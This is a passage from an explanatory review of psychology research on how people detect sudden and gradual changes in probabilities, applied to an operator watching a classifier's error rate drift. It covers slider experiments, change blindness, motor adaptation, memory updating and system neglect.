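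They had already challenged the theory behind the steps in a 2023 paper, *In defence of associative models*. They found that a running average, combined with a separate process for deciding when to respond, explained the published data better than Gallistel and colleagues' model did. In this account, a person's private estimate changes after every draw, but the person moves the slider only after accumulating enough evidence that its position is out of date. The slider can therefore move in steps even though the estimate changes constantly.

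In Forsgren and colleagues' first new experiment, 30 participants tracked a probability that followed a sine wave with a cycle of either 200 or 500 draws. Their estimates were off by an average of 33 percentage points with the fast wave and 25 with the slow one, compared with 16 for Ricci and Gallistel's participants. Someone who left the slider at 50% throughout would have been off by about 32. Forsgren and colleagues then realised that the earlier experimenters had told participants the probability would change, but they themselves had not.

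Their second experiment varied what participants were told and how much effort it took to change an estimate. Sixty participants made 2,000 draws with the slow wave, and most received vouchers worth more if they were more accurate. Some participants were told that the contents of the box might change after any draw, quickly or slowly, and others were told nothing about changes. Some needed the usual effort to change their estimate, while for others the slider followed the mouse directly, so changing the estimate took hardly more effort than keeping it.

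| Told to expect changes? | Effort of changing the estimate | Average error | Average draws between changes of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 28 points | 8 |
| No | High | 31 points | 40 |
| Yes | Low | 26 points | 5 |
| Yes | High | 16 points | 10 |

Participants held their estimates for longer when changing them took more effort, whether or not they knew about the changes in probability. Two people who waited 126 and 195 draws between changes to their estimates account for much of the 40-draw average, but the analysis as a whole still showed a clear effect of effort. Information about the changes in probability halved the error when effort was high, but reduced it only from 28 points to 26 when effort was low. Only the combination of information and high effort, which the earlier experiments had used, reproduced their long holds and good accuracy.

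Surprisingly, people were more accurate when answering was harder. Forsgren and colleagues suggest as a possibility that participants treated the awkward slider as a clue. Those who knew that the probability would change may have inferred that it would change slowly enough to follow with occasional moves, while those who didn't know may have inferred that they seldom needed to move the slider. Waiting for more draws before each move would also have averaged out some of the noise.

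Slow reactions explained little of the inaccuracy. In the second experiment, estimates that lagged behind the wave accounted for 13% to 20% of the error, depending on the group, and changing estimates too rarely accounted for 5% to 14%, so most of the error had other sources.

However, the effort of moving a slider doesn't fully explain why people keep the same estimate. Schirmeister (2022), in *Perception of Probabilities which are Subject to Change*, compared people whose previous answer remained on the screen with people who had to produce a new estimate on every trial. The second group still repeated the same estimate over long series of trials. Schirmeister concludes that testing a hypothesis and keeping it until it fails is a basic part of how people estimate probabilities. But repeating a remembered number is easier than working out a new one, so the experiment reduced the effort people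 saved by repeating an estimate but didn't eliminate it.

### What the dispute leaves settled

The position of a slider doesn't fully record what a person believes. In their second experiment, Forsgren and colleagues asked participants to draw how the probability had changed. About 35 of the 60 drew a line that went up and down, although they struggled to get its height and timing right. Many people whose estimates were inaccurate had therefore still understood that the probability went back and forth.

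Neither a running average nor a series of hypotheses is likely to be the whole explanation. In the Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation*, Forsgren and colleagues call the earlier conclusions premature and propose that people both keep track of outcomes and form and test ideas about what produces them. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the rival models to people's judgements of an automated aid, the two-kernel rule did best overall, but other models fitted many individuals better.

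The explicit reports of change in Gallistel and colleagues' experiment don't show which account is right either. Someone who keeps a fast and a slow average could report a change when the gap between them was large, and take the report back when the gap closed. This doesn't explain as easily why people sometimes withdrew a report only after many more draws, because by then the fast average would have retained almost nothing of the outcomes that prompted the report. Those people probably had some memory of what the sequence was like before and after the supposed change.

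The experiments are weaker evidence about small changes than about large ones. In Khaw and colleagues' version, each new share of green rings was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average change was about 33 percentage points. For an ideal observer, each draw after a rise from 33% to 67% gives about eleven times as much evidence as each checked decision after a classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 10%. Participants in this study, and in those by Robinson, by Gallistel and colleagues, and by Ricci and Gallistel, also knew that changes would come.

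## Are sudden changes easier to notice than gradual ones?

Most of the probabilities in those experiments changed suddenly. People notice sudden changes much more easily than gradual ones when they can see the thing that changes. An error rate is different, because people can't tell from a single output that it has changed.

### Changes in plain view

Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one object, such as the chimney of a house, slowly faded in or out over 12 seconds. The viewers knew that something would appear or disappear. They searched for the change, then clicked where they thought it had happened, and were right for 64% of the pictures. When an object slowly changed colour instead, they were right only 31% of the time. Some of these successes were probably luck. People who saw only one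 version of each picture and guessed what would change picked the right place 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colours.

The same changes were easy to find when they happened all at once. Nine other people saw the first version of each picture for a quarter of a second, followed immediately by the second version. They found 97% of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92% of the colour changes, although they had far less time to study the original.

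The usual explanation is that a sudden change produces a transient, a brief signal at one place in the visual field that automatically draws attention there. Experimenters can hide this signal by blanking the screen while the picture changes, because the blank produces signals everywhere. When Simons and colleagues did this, viewers found 57% of the object changes and 41% of the colour changes. Earlier researchers had flashed shapes onto the picture without covering the part that changed, and people still missed many changes. This suggests that people miss a change when nothing draws their attention to it, even if it is in full view.

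People also miss changes that fade in slowly, even when nothing distracts them. In the films that Simons and colleagues used, each frame differed from the one before by less than 1% of the full change. Viewers could see the change if they were already looking at the right spot, but it didn't draw their eyes there. Within the range tested, they were no better at finding changes that covered more of the picture or involved a greater shift in colour.

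Viewers found slow colour changes less often than colour changes hidden by a blank screen, even though the slow changes were visible throughout. Simons and colleagues suggest that people don't try to memorise the scene when they expect a visible change to catch their attention, whereas people who know the screen will go blank realise they need to remember it. In a pilot study, one participant decided on her own to rely on memory, so she examined the picture at the start of each film, closed her eyes until the end, and then looked for differences.

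In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect. They turned cartoons into 20-second videos in which a large object near the centre, such as a car, changed colour over 16 seconds. Up to three other things in each video changed quickly, such as a rocket that tilted the other way within a second. Participants knew that some features of the picture might change but were not told about slow changes. After each video, they described any changes they had noticed.

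In one experiment, 82 people watched five videos each, and three of them noticed a slow change, a detection rate of 0.7%. In another version, a mark at the centre of the screen encouraged 50 people to look at or near the coloured object at the start and end. One of them noticed one slow change, a rate of 0.4%. The two groups noticed 58% and 53% of the quick changes, so they were paying attention.

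These figures exaggerate the effect of speed because the quick changes happened to different objects from the slow ones, and because Frey and colleagues had chosen videos in which nobody in an earlier experiment had noticed the slow changes. That experiment used more colours and pictures, and 12% of its 923 participants noticed the slow change. A fairer comparison comes from three videos in which an object turned from yellow to orange. None of the 50 people shown the slow change noticed it, but nearly 80% of 32 others noticed the quick one. The object and colours were the same in both cases, so the difference must be due mainly to speed.

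The quick changes might also have distracted people from the slow ones, so Frey and colleagues made videos with only a slow change. Fifty-eight people watched three each and noticed four of the 174 changes, or 2.3%.

### A jump that nobody can see

When a classifier's error rate jumps, no single output stands out the way an object suddenly disappearing from view does. The main exception is a system that had never been wrong, because its first error is unlike anything the user has seen from it.

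Researchers can use sounds to test whether a sudden change in probabilities still produces a transient. In *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments*, Boubenec, Lawlor and colleagues (2017) played 12 listeners a continuous stream of random tones, with some pitches more common than others. At a random moment, two ranges of pitch became 50% to 140% more common, but no new tones were added. Listeners had to press a button as soon as they noticed the change.

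Listeners detected large changes more often and faster than small ones. They also did better when they had heard more of the original mixture before it changed, up to a point. Both results would be expected if listeners were estimating probabilities, since a change is hard to recognise without a good idea of what came before. In the photographs, by contrast, larger changes were no easier to find.

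Boubenec and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 other listeners. Electrodes over the auditory areas picked up a strong response when the sound began but none when its statistics changed. They could have missed a weak response, but there was no sign of a brief one that might draw attention to the change. Further back on the head, a signal built up after the change, and it built up faster when the change was larger. Similar signals appear in other tasks where people accumulate evidence before making a decision, so the listeners seem to have recognized the sudden change gradually.

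One model that accounted for the listeners' performance compares a fast running average with a slow one, much like the two-kernel delta rule. An operator who monitored a classifier this way would detect sudden changes more easily than gradual ones, even without a transient. Suppose the operator's fast average has a learning rate of 0.05 and the slow one 0.01. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10%, the fast average rises sooner, and the gap between the two reaches an average of 2.7 percentage points after about 40 checked decisions. The gap then shrinks as the slow average rises too. If the error rate instead rises evenly over 1,000 decisions, both averages follow it closely, and the gap never exceeds about 0.4 points on average. Even when the error rate stays at 5%, chance makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

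An operator who relied on this comparison would therefore have some chance of noticing the jump but almost none of noticing the drift, however much evidence the drift eventually supplied, because the operator's memory is too short for such a slow change. With a learning rate of 0.001, the slow average would have a memory ten times as long, and the gap would reach about 3 points by the end of the drift and take hundreds of decisions to close. Boubenec and colleagues used only sudden changes, so they did not test whether listeners would miss slow ones in this way.

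People often miss sudden changes in probability too. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning* (Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene, 2015), 18 people followed long sequences of two sounds or two images. The chance of each depended on the one before it, and these chances occasionally jumped to new values. Participants knew to look out for the jumps, and they could stop the sequence at any time to report one and say how long ago it had happened.

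Their hit rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by only 0.23. Perfect detection would give a difference of 1, and random reports about 0. Someone with a false-alarm rate of 20%, for example, would have a hit rate of 43%. The task was demanding, because participants had to track two probabilities at once and answer questions roughly every 15 items. Gallistel and colleagues' participants, who reported large changes reliably, had only one probability to track.

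Many of the mistakes in Meyniel and colleagues' experiment were reasonable. Participants tended to miss a jump when the sequence contained little evidence of it, and to report a false one when chance had produced a sequence that looked like a jump. In one session, a participant stopped at the 50th item and reported a jump around the 30th. There had been no jump, but according to the ideal observer, one was likely. The experiment had no gradual changes, so it can't show whether people would have done worse with gradual ones. It does show that sudden changes in probability can be hard to notice, even for people who are waiting for them.

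A sudden break in a pattern can briefly make people worse at noticing other events, as Ward, Simpson and Press (2026) found in *Violating statistical structure impairs detection of deviant and incidental events*. In their experiments, shapes kept appearing around the same part of a circle and then moved to a different part without warning. This move was far easier to see than a rise in an error rate. Participants had to press a key when one of the shapes changed briefly or when a small ring appeared at the centre of the screen, and they missed more of these events just after the move than before it. Performance took several trials to recover after a single move, but it recovered immediately when moves were frequent.

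### Learning from jumps and from drift

Learning researchers have compared sudden and gradual changes more directly. In *multiple cue probability learning*, people predict an outcome from several imperfect clues and learn from feedback how much each clue is worth. In *Learning in a changing environment*, Speekenbrink and Shanks (2010) changed the relation between clues and outcomes partway through such tasks, either abruptly or gradually. Participants adjusted their predictions in both cases, and there was no evidence that they did so in qualitatively different ways. They also had good insight into what they had learned.

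If sudden changes in probability especially drew attention, people might respond to them in a distinct way, such as by switching rapidly to new predictions. The absence of such a response is some evidence that sudden changes don't have this effect. But responses to sudden and gradual changes could be the same in kind and still differ in speed or strength, and adjusting a prediction is different from noticing that something has changed.

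*Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a more recent comparison, did find a qualitative difference in how people respond to the two kinds of change. Participants moved a paddle around a ring to catch beams of light from a star. For 30 of them, the average direction of the beams jumped at unpredictable moments, and for another 30 it shifted slightly on every trial. The jump group corrected for a much larger share of a big miss than of a small one, as if a big miss meant that the old direction no longer applied. The drift group corrected for a similar share of each miss, except when the miss was very small. Each group behaved much like an ideal observer who knew which kind of change to expect.

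The instructions had told participants how the direction would change, so the experiment shows that people can treat drift and jumps differently when they know which they face, but not that they can work this out for themselves. People who faced drift caught slightly fewer beams than people who faced jumps (77% compared with 81%), although they chose the wider of two paddles more often. However, the experiment wasn't designed to make the total amount of change the same for drift and jumps, so it can't show that the speed of change caused this difference.

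Both groups often left the paddle where it was after a very small miss. One of the paper's reviewers objected that a fully Bayesian observer would rarely do this, so it may be a rule of thumb. People did the same in the slider experiments. This habit probably matters more with drift, which consists entirely of small changes, because someone who ignores each small discrepancy may not respond until many have added up.

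Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues have studied gradual change in a setting where people earn money by noticing it. In an experiment reported in *Choice adaptation to increasing and decreasing event probabilities* (Cheyette, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2016), people chose 100 times between two buttons. One always gave 250 points. The other gave either 500 points or nothing, and its chance of giving 500 changed by one percentage point per trial. For some people it fell from 100% to 1%, and for others it rose from 1% to 100%. In both cases, the two buttons were equally good at about the 50th trial, and after that switching buttons earned more points on average.

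When the risky button was getting worse, the share of people who chose it fell to half on the 50th trial, exactly when it should have. When the button was getting better, the share didn't reach half until the 98th. People learned only the result of the button they pressed, so those who avoided the risky button couldn't see it improve. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez, 2022) tested whether this explained the delay by showing some participants the results of both buttons on every trial. Even then, in the second half of the task, these participants picked the better button 64% of the time if the risky one was getting worse, but only 52% of the time if it was getting better.

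When people saw the results of both buttons, the two conditions differed almost only in the direction of the change. The speed, size and evidence were the same, and an ideal observer would have detected either change equally well. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that improvement is harder to detect than deterioration. The choices alone don't prove this, because people also like certainty. When the risky button paid out half the time throughout, making the two buttons equally good on average, people who saw both results still chose the risky one only 44% of the time. Some people who were slow to switch to the risky button when it improved may have noticed the improvement and still preferred a sure 250 points.

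A questionnaire at the end asked participants whether one button had been better at one stage and worse at another. Those who had recognised the change estimated fairly well when it happened. On average, they placed the turning point around trial 40 if they had seen both results and around trial 60 if they had seen only their own. So people can notice a gradual change in a probability, at least when it covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 in 100 trials. This change was as fast as Ricci and Gallistel's sine wave and far faster than the classifier's drift.

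Neither experiment included a sudden change for comparison. Cheyette and colleagues describe an earlier study of a similar task by Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez, in which the probabilities changed suddenly. Groups made better choices than individuals while the probabilities were stable, but lost this advantage after the change. Konstantinidis and colleagues report the explanation that groups remember more, so the old results influence their choices for longer. Sudden changes can therefore also be hard to adapt to, particularly for people who know the old system well.

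### Changing only the speed

To test whether speed itself matters, an experimenter has to give two groups a change with the same start and end, sudden for one group and gradual for the other. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) used this design to study cheating. Participants saw pictures of a jar that held about $10 in pennies and had to approve or reject someone else's estimate of the amount. For one group, the estimates were honest for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other, they rose by 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates.

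Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to approve the inflated estimates when the estimates had risen gradually. They cited research on visual change blindness and argued that people might fail to notice a gradual decline in honesty for similar reasons. But in February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where their data came from, that a direct replication had failed to confirm the result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims and never had access to the raw data. Even if the result were sound, we could learn little from it about error rates, because each estimate of $14 was visibly too high on its own.

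In the closest experiment with a probability, Forsgren and colleagues' participants tracked a slow wave more accurately than a fast one. This is the opposite of the result with the photographs, but it makes sense if people are only trying to keep an estimate up to date, because a slow change gives them more time to adjust. It doesn't show that slow changes are easier to recognise as changes. Both waves were also smooth, so the experiment compared slower and faster gradual changes, not gradual and sudden ones.

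The only established advantage of sudden changes in error rate is statistical. The ideal observer needs about 100 checked decisions to detect the classifier's jump, compared with about 650 for its drift. Quick colour changes are easier to notice than slow ones almost entirely because they produce a transient, which right and wrong labels don't. People may have some further difficulty with drift, for instance because they forget the earlier error rate, but no published experiment seems to have measured this by varying only how fast an error rate rises.

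Such an experiment would have to compare people with the ideal observer as well as with each other. Suppose that people took 300 checked decisions to report the jump and 1,950 to report the drift. Both figures are three times what the ideal observer would need, so the whole difference between them could come from the statistics. If people took 300 decisions to report the jump but never reported the drift, the statistics alone could not explain the difference. The experiment would also need a group whose error rate never changed, to show how many of the reports were false alarms. It would be long, but no longer than the experiments with coloured rings.

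The statistical disadvantage of drift is also temporary. Once the error rate has settled at 10%, an operator who compares 300 early decisions containing 15 errors with 300 recent ones containing 30 has the same evidence of a change whether the rate rose gradually or suddenly. This comparison is possible only if the operator has kept the early record and thinks to look at it.

People may mistake a gradual change for a sudden one. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) compared people's responses to equivalent gradual trends shown either as continuous data, such as average temperatures, or as yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.4 standard deviations greater. Computer models and follow-up experiments with another 398 people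 suggested that this was because yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden shifts.

A record of right and wrong labels is also yes-or-no data. People judged the impact of lake data covering a long period, so the result may not apply to an operator who sees one label at a time. But it fits the finding that people revise their estimates in steps even when a probability changes smoothly. An operator might therefore remember a classifier's gradual decline as a sudden failure, and look for a software update that never happened.

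## Can people adjust to a change without knowing that it happened?

An operator who never notices that a classifier has got worse may still treat it differently, for instance by checking more of its labels. Studies of arm movements, where researchers can measure adjustment and awareness separately, provide the clearest evidence that people can adjust to a change they haven't noticed.

### Reaching with a rotated cursor

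In these studies, people reach for a target with a hand they can't see, while a cursor on a screen shows the hand's position. The researcher then rotates the cursor's path. If the rotation is 30° to the right, reaching straight for the target sends the cursor too far right, so people have to learn to move their hand 30° to the left of the target. When the researcher removes the rotation, people who have adapted miss to the left for a while, which researchers call an after-effect.

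In *Adaptation to gradual as compared with sudden visuo-motor distortions*, Kagerer, Contreras-Vidal and Stelmach (1997) had one group practise with a 90° rotation throughout and another work up to 90° in steps of 10°. Once both groups faced the full rotation, the group that had reached it in steps moved faster and more accurately, and later had larger after-effects. Small steps helped people adapt, but these results don't show whether anyone knew about the rotation.

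Werner, Strüder and Donchin (2019) also measured awareness in *Intermanual transfer of visuomotor adaptation is related to awareness*. Their 48 participants faced a rotation of 30° or 75°, introduced either all at once or in steps of 3°. Afterwards, the researchers hid the cursor and asked participants to make some reaches using what they had learned and others as they had at the start. People who know what they have learned can stop using it when asked, while those who don't will aim to one side in both kinds of reach. For example, someone who has learned to aim 30° to the left but still aims 24° to the left when trying to reach normally can control only 6° of the 30°, which gives an awareness index of 0.2.

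Awareness was highest among people who faced the 75° rotation all at once, and clearly lower among those who reached 75° in small steps. With the 30° rotation, the speed of the change made no clear difference. Both groups corrected for about 25° and had little awareness of what they had learned. This suggests that people become aware of a rotation when they make a large error, and that even a sudden change can be too small to cause one. The comparison at 75° isn't perfect, because the gradual group reached the full rotation only at the end of practice, when it had corrected for about 52°, compared with 70° in the sudden group.

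An earlier experiment with sudden rotations also found that awareness depends on their size. Werner, van Aken and colleagues (2015), in *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size*, told participants that there would be a distortion but not what kind. The average awareness index was 0.02 after rotations of 20° and 40°, and 0.13 after a rotation of 60°.

This index measures whether people understand a distortion well enough to control their response to it. Someone could score zero and still feel that something was wrong, so it also helps to ask people what they noticed. In *Concurrent Implicit Adaptation to Multiple Opposite Perturbations* (Bernier, Puygrenier and Danion, 2023), 25 people used a joystick to move a cursor to five targets. Without telling them, the researchers rotated the cursor's path by 5° one way for two of the targets and 5° the other way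 for another two. Participants fully corrected for both rotations within 300 movements. Only three said afterwards that the cursor had stopped going where they intended. When asked for a reason, people mostly mentioned tiredness or poor concentration, and nobody mentioned a change in direction.

However, questionnaires can fail to detect awareness. In the 2015 experiment, the researchers explained the rotation in detail to a separate group of eight people, but two of them still scored as unaware of it on the questionnaire.

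### Mistaking a change for one's own error

The people who blamed tiredness had corrected for the change but misjudged its cause. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated this kind of mistake in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*. They increased the cursor's rotation by half a degree per reach, up to 70°, then reduced it to 25°. At three points they hid the cursor and told participants to move straight to the target. Participants had done this easily after a brief, sudden 70° rotation that the researchers had explained to them, but after the gradual change they missed by 10° to 14° on average.

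Wang and colleagues think that people attribute part of the error to their own inaccurate movements, and keep correcting for this perceived bias when told to stop compensating for the rotation. To test this, the researchers described the coming rotation to one new group, and told another only that people's movements tend to become biased over time. Both groups corrected for the rotation about equally well while they could see the cursor. But compared with the first experiment, the after-effect was about 6° smaller in the group told about the rotation and about 9° larger in the group told about biased movements. People can therefore perform equally well while holding different beliefs about what has changed.

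Gradual change doesn't always increase unconscious adaptation. In *Adapting to visuomotor rotations in stepped increments increases implicit motor learning*, Modchalingam, Ciccone and colleagues (2023) warned 105 people that the cursor might behave differently, then introduced a 60° rotation all at once, by one degree with every reach, or in several steps with practice at each. By the end, all three groups were correcting for about 86% of the rotation. When the researchers hid the cursor and told participants to drop any deliberate strategy, the stepped group still reached about 22° off target, compared with 11° for the gradual group and 12° for the sudden group. Time to settle at each step seems to have mattered more than a smooth increase.

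In these experiments, the cursor shows how far and in which direction a reach missed, whereas a wrong label shows only that the classifier was wrong. *Implicit reward-based motor learning* describes an experiment with feedback closer to the classifier's. People found out only whether each reach had hit a hidden zone, which gradually moved until it was 7.5° or 25° from the visible target. They followed the zone in both cases, but when the feedback stopped and the researchers told them to reach for the target itself, they missed by only 2° to 3°.

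Most of the adjustment to the 25° shift must therefore have been deliberate. In *The relationship between reinforcement and explicit control during visuomotor adaptation*, Codol, Holland and Galea (2018) similarly found that hit-or-miss feedback helped people retain a correction for a 20° rotation, but the benefit disappeared when they were told to stop aiming off target. So an operator who learns only whether labels are right or wrong may adjust more consciously than someone who can see a cursor miss.

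### Revising an old memory or starting a new one

Someone who adjusts to a change may also lose track of how things were before it. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues, 2014) explains this with a latent-cause model. The model assumes that observations come from hidden states of the world, that each state changes slowly, and that the world occasionally jumps from one state to another. The learner revises an existing memory if a new observation seems to come from a familiar state, but starts a new memory and leaves the old one unchanged if the state seems new.

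Whether the learner revises an old memory or starts a new one depends on how well the observation fits the old memory and how likely a new state seemed beforehand. In the model, explanations with fewer states are more probable at the outset, so the learner needs good evidence to infer a new state. Suppose a learner expects a value of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 5. Before each observation, the learner gives a new state a 5% chance, and a new state is equally likely to produce any value on the scale. An observation of 55 lowers the chance of a new state to about 1%, so the learner revises the old memory, whereas an observation of 70 raises it to about 95%, so the learner starts a new one.

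Now suppose the values rise from 50 to 70 in steps of 5, and the learner's expectation catches up after each step. Each step is then no more surprising than the first 55. The learner ends up with a single memory that has moved to 70, and no separate memory of 50.

Gershman and colleagues tested this idea with 32 students, who saw sequences of 18 lines. Each line differed a little from the one before in length and angle, and the students had to predict the next one. In half of the sequences, the change between the ninth and tenth lines was four times as large as the others. The total change from the first line to the last was about the same with or without this jump. At the end of each sequence, the students had to reproduce one of the first three lines from memory.

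After a gradual sequence, the lines the students drew were further from the true first line and closer to the last one than after a sequence with a jump. A general tendency to remember recent lines better can't explain this, because it would affect both kinds of sequence equally. The jump seems to have protected the memory of the first line. The researchers didn't test whether the students had noticed the jump, so the experiment is evidence about what people remember of an earlier state, not about whether they detect a change.

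An experiment with rats is closer to the classifier in that it involved a changing probability. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), Gershman, Jones and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. The next day, the rats heard the tone 24 times. One group received no more shocks. The other two groups each received five shocks during the first 15 tones, one at longer and longer intervals and the other at shorter and shorter ones. No rat received a shock with the last nine tones.

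The researchers measured fear as the share of the tone that the rats spent frozen. They tested some rats a month later and others after two shocks without the tone, which usually revive the fear.

| How the shocks ended | Freezing at the end of training and a month later | Freezing at the end of training and after the two extra shocks |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 24%, then 28% | 13%, then 54% |
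| After becoming rarer | 30%, then 22% | 26%, then 32% |
| After becoming more frequent | 27%, then 34% | 23%, then 56% |

Fear returned least in rats whose shocks had gradually become rarer. The third group had received just as many shocks, so the order of the shocks must have made the difference. The researchers conclude that the gradual change weakened the original memory that the tone was dangerous, whereas the abrupt change left that memory intact and added a second memory that the tone was safe.

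Kennedy, Lee and colleagues also found that fear was less likely to return after a gradual change, in their case a series of weaker and weaker shocks (*Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, 2024). Evidence from people is mixed. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues reported a similar benefit among 31 people who learned to expect an unpleasant blast of air (*Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, 2015). A later experiment was inconclusive because people in the gradual group still expected the unpleasant event at the end of training (*The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses*).

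If the latent-cause account is right, an operator might respond to a sudden jump in a classifier's error rate from 5% to 10% by revising the old memory, just as after a drift, because a single wrong label is weak evidence of a new state. A cluster of errors or an announcement would be more likely to prompt a new memory and preserve the old one. No study of classifiers has tested these predictions.

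### Why some changes interrupt people

Pupil size can hint at which changes make the brain abandon its expectations. In *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019) played people sequences of tones at 20 tones a second. Some sequences repeated the same ten tones and then became random, while others started randomly and then began to repeat a pattern. Listeners had to press a button when they heard a short silence, so the changes in pattern were irrelevant to their task.

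The listeners' pupils widened about a second after a regular pattern broke down, but not after one emerged. This widening is an indirect sign that the brain has released noradrenaline, a chemical that may act as an interrupt signal when expectations fail. The emerging patterns were still audible. Other listeners, whom the researchers asked to report changes, reliably detected both kinds, and their pupils widened for both.

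The difference probably arises because one tone out of place breaks a repeating pattern, while any tone can occur in a random sequence, so no single tone shows that the randomness has ended. A classifier's errors are more like the random sequence, because even a good classifier can produce any given wrong label. A rise in its error rate may therefore not interrupt an operator who is busy with something else. An unbroken run of errors might, since the listeners' pupils also widened when random tones changed to a single repeated tone. Both suggestions go beyond the experiment, which used only sudden changes in sound.

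### A standard that moves

People may also fail to notice a change because their standard of judgement changes with it. In 2018, Levari and colleagues described an effect they called prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents, summarises their experiment with coloured dots. Participants judged dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple, with the two colours equally common at first. When blue dots became rare, participants were more likely to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. In separate experiments, Levari and colleagues found similar shifts in judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

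Someone whose idea of blue has widened in this way may think that blue dots are still fairly common. Their judgements have adjusted to the new mixture, and the adjustment hides how much the mixture has changed.

Later research has found that the effect can depend on whether people are told after each judgement if they were right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, explains that rarity usually has the opposite effect, making people less willing to say that they have found a target. In a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found this usual reluctance when people received feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only slightly, and that could have been chance.

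For checked decisions, the standard can't shift in this way, because a truck labelled as a tank is wrong however common such errors become. But an operator who is asked whether a classifier makes "serious" mistakes or is "reliable enough" has no fixed standard. If the process also works in reverse, operators might narrow their idea of a serious mistake as mistakes become more common, and so report no change. This is a guess, because people in the experiments judged colours, faces and medical images, not the quality of an automated system.

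### What an adjusted operator could report

Suppose an operator checks one label in ten when a classifier's error rate is 5%, and one in five after it has drifted to 10%. The extra checking doesn't prove that the operator knows about the drift. A person who follows a running average could behave this way without comparing the present with the past. In studies of automation, how much people rely on an aid can change with its reliability while their stated trust does not. The operator might even attribute the extra checks to tiredness, as people did when the cursor went off course.

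The adjustment may protect the operator from some of the extra errors, but the operator can't warn anyone else about a change they haven't noticed. A supplier that waits for complaints would hear nothing, and a colleague who takes over the next shift would not know that the labels now need more checking.

Asking the operator directly might not help much. If the drift has altered the operator's memory of the early error rate, they might remember 8% instead of 5%, and the difference from a current rate of 10% would look small enough to be chance. No study seems to have tested whether this happens with classifiers, but the experiment with lines suggests a way to test it. Researchers could raise a classifier's error rate suddenly for some operators and gradually for others, then ask all of them how often the classifier was wrong at the start. They would also need to ask whether the operators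 had noticed a change, since someone may remember the early rate correctly without having compared it with the current one.

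## When do people miss real changes and report false ones?

Some operators fail to notice a real change, and others report a change after only a run of bad luck. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) argue that which mistake people make depends on the system they are watching. According to their theory of system neglect, people respond mainly to the latest signals and give too little weight to how informative those signals are and how often the system changes.

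### Reacting to the signal and neglecting the system

In Massey and Wu's first study, 40 people watched a computer draw balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before each draw, the computer might switch to a mostly blue bin, and it never switched back. After each of ten draws, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for accurate answers. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and how much of each bin was its main colour (60%, 75% or 90%). A blue ball was stronger evidence of a switch when the main colour made up more of each bin.

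The four chances and three mixtures make a grid of 12 systems. If the first two balls are both blue, the probability of a switch in the four corners of the grid is:

| Chance of a switch before each draw | Similar bins (60% main colour) | Very different bins (90% main colour) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 65% |
| 20% | 52% | 96% |

Someone who answered 50% every time would overreact badly in the stable system with noisy signals (top left) and underreact badly in the unstable system with precise signals (bottom right). System neglect predicts a milder version of this pattern.

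In the most unstable system with the most precise signals, a blue ball should have raised participants' estimates by 23 percentage points, but it typically raised them by 12. In the most stable system with the noisiest signals, it should have raised them by 6 points but raised them by 2. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems, so this study does not show that people generally see changes that aren't there. It supports system neglect only in a relative sense, because participants fell furthest short where a signal should have moved their estimates most. The model Massey and Wu fitted to the answers implies that participants behaved as if the chance of a switch ranged from about 3% to 10%, when it actually ranged from 2% to 20%. They also behaved as if blue balls were two to six times as likely after a switch, when the true range was 1.5 to nine times.

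Random mistakes could explain some of this, since someone who should answer 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. Massey and Wu therefore ran a study in which the right final answer was close to 40%, 50% or 60% for every system. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons between systems still matched the theory's predictions.

Overreaction was much more common when 50 other people had to predict the colour of the next ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal observer would have. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. In the stable, noisy condition, they first did so when the probability of a switch was only 11% on average, and in the unstable, precise condition they waited until it was 90%. They were less cautious than the 90% implies, because a single blue ball in that condition can move the probability from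 20% to about 75%, so even an ideal observer would never have changed its prediction at close to 50%.

Massey and Wu suggest that people who give probabilities adjust their previous answer too little, while people who choose between two colours can't make small adjustments. If so, an operator might be slow to revise a stated error rate but too quick to stop following a classifier after a few bad labels.

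### Where the classifier falls

The classifier in the running example is noisier and more stable than any system in Massey and Wu's grid. When its error rate goes from 5% to 10%, each checked decision provides about a quarter as much evidence as a ball from the most similar bins. If changes come once in 1,000 decisions, they are also 20 times rarer than in the most stable system tested. If the pattern extends to such systems, operators should be prone to false alarms.

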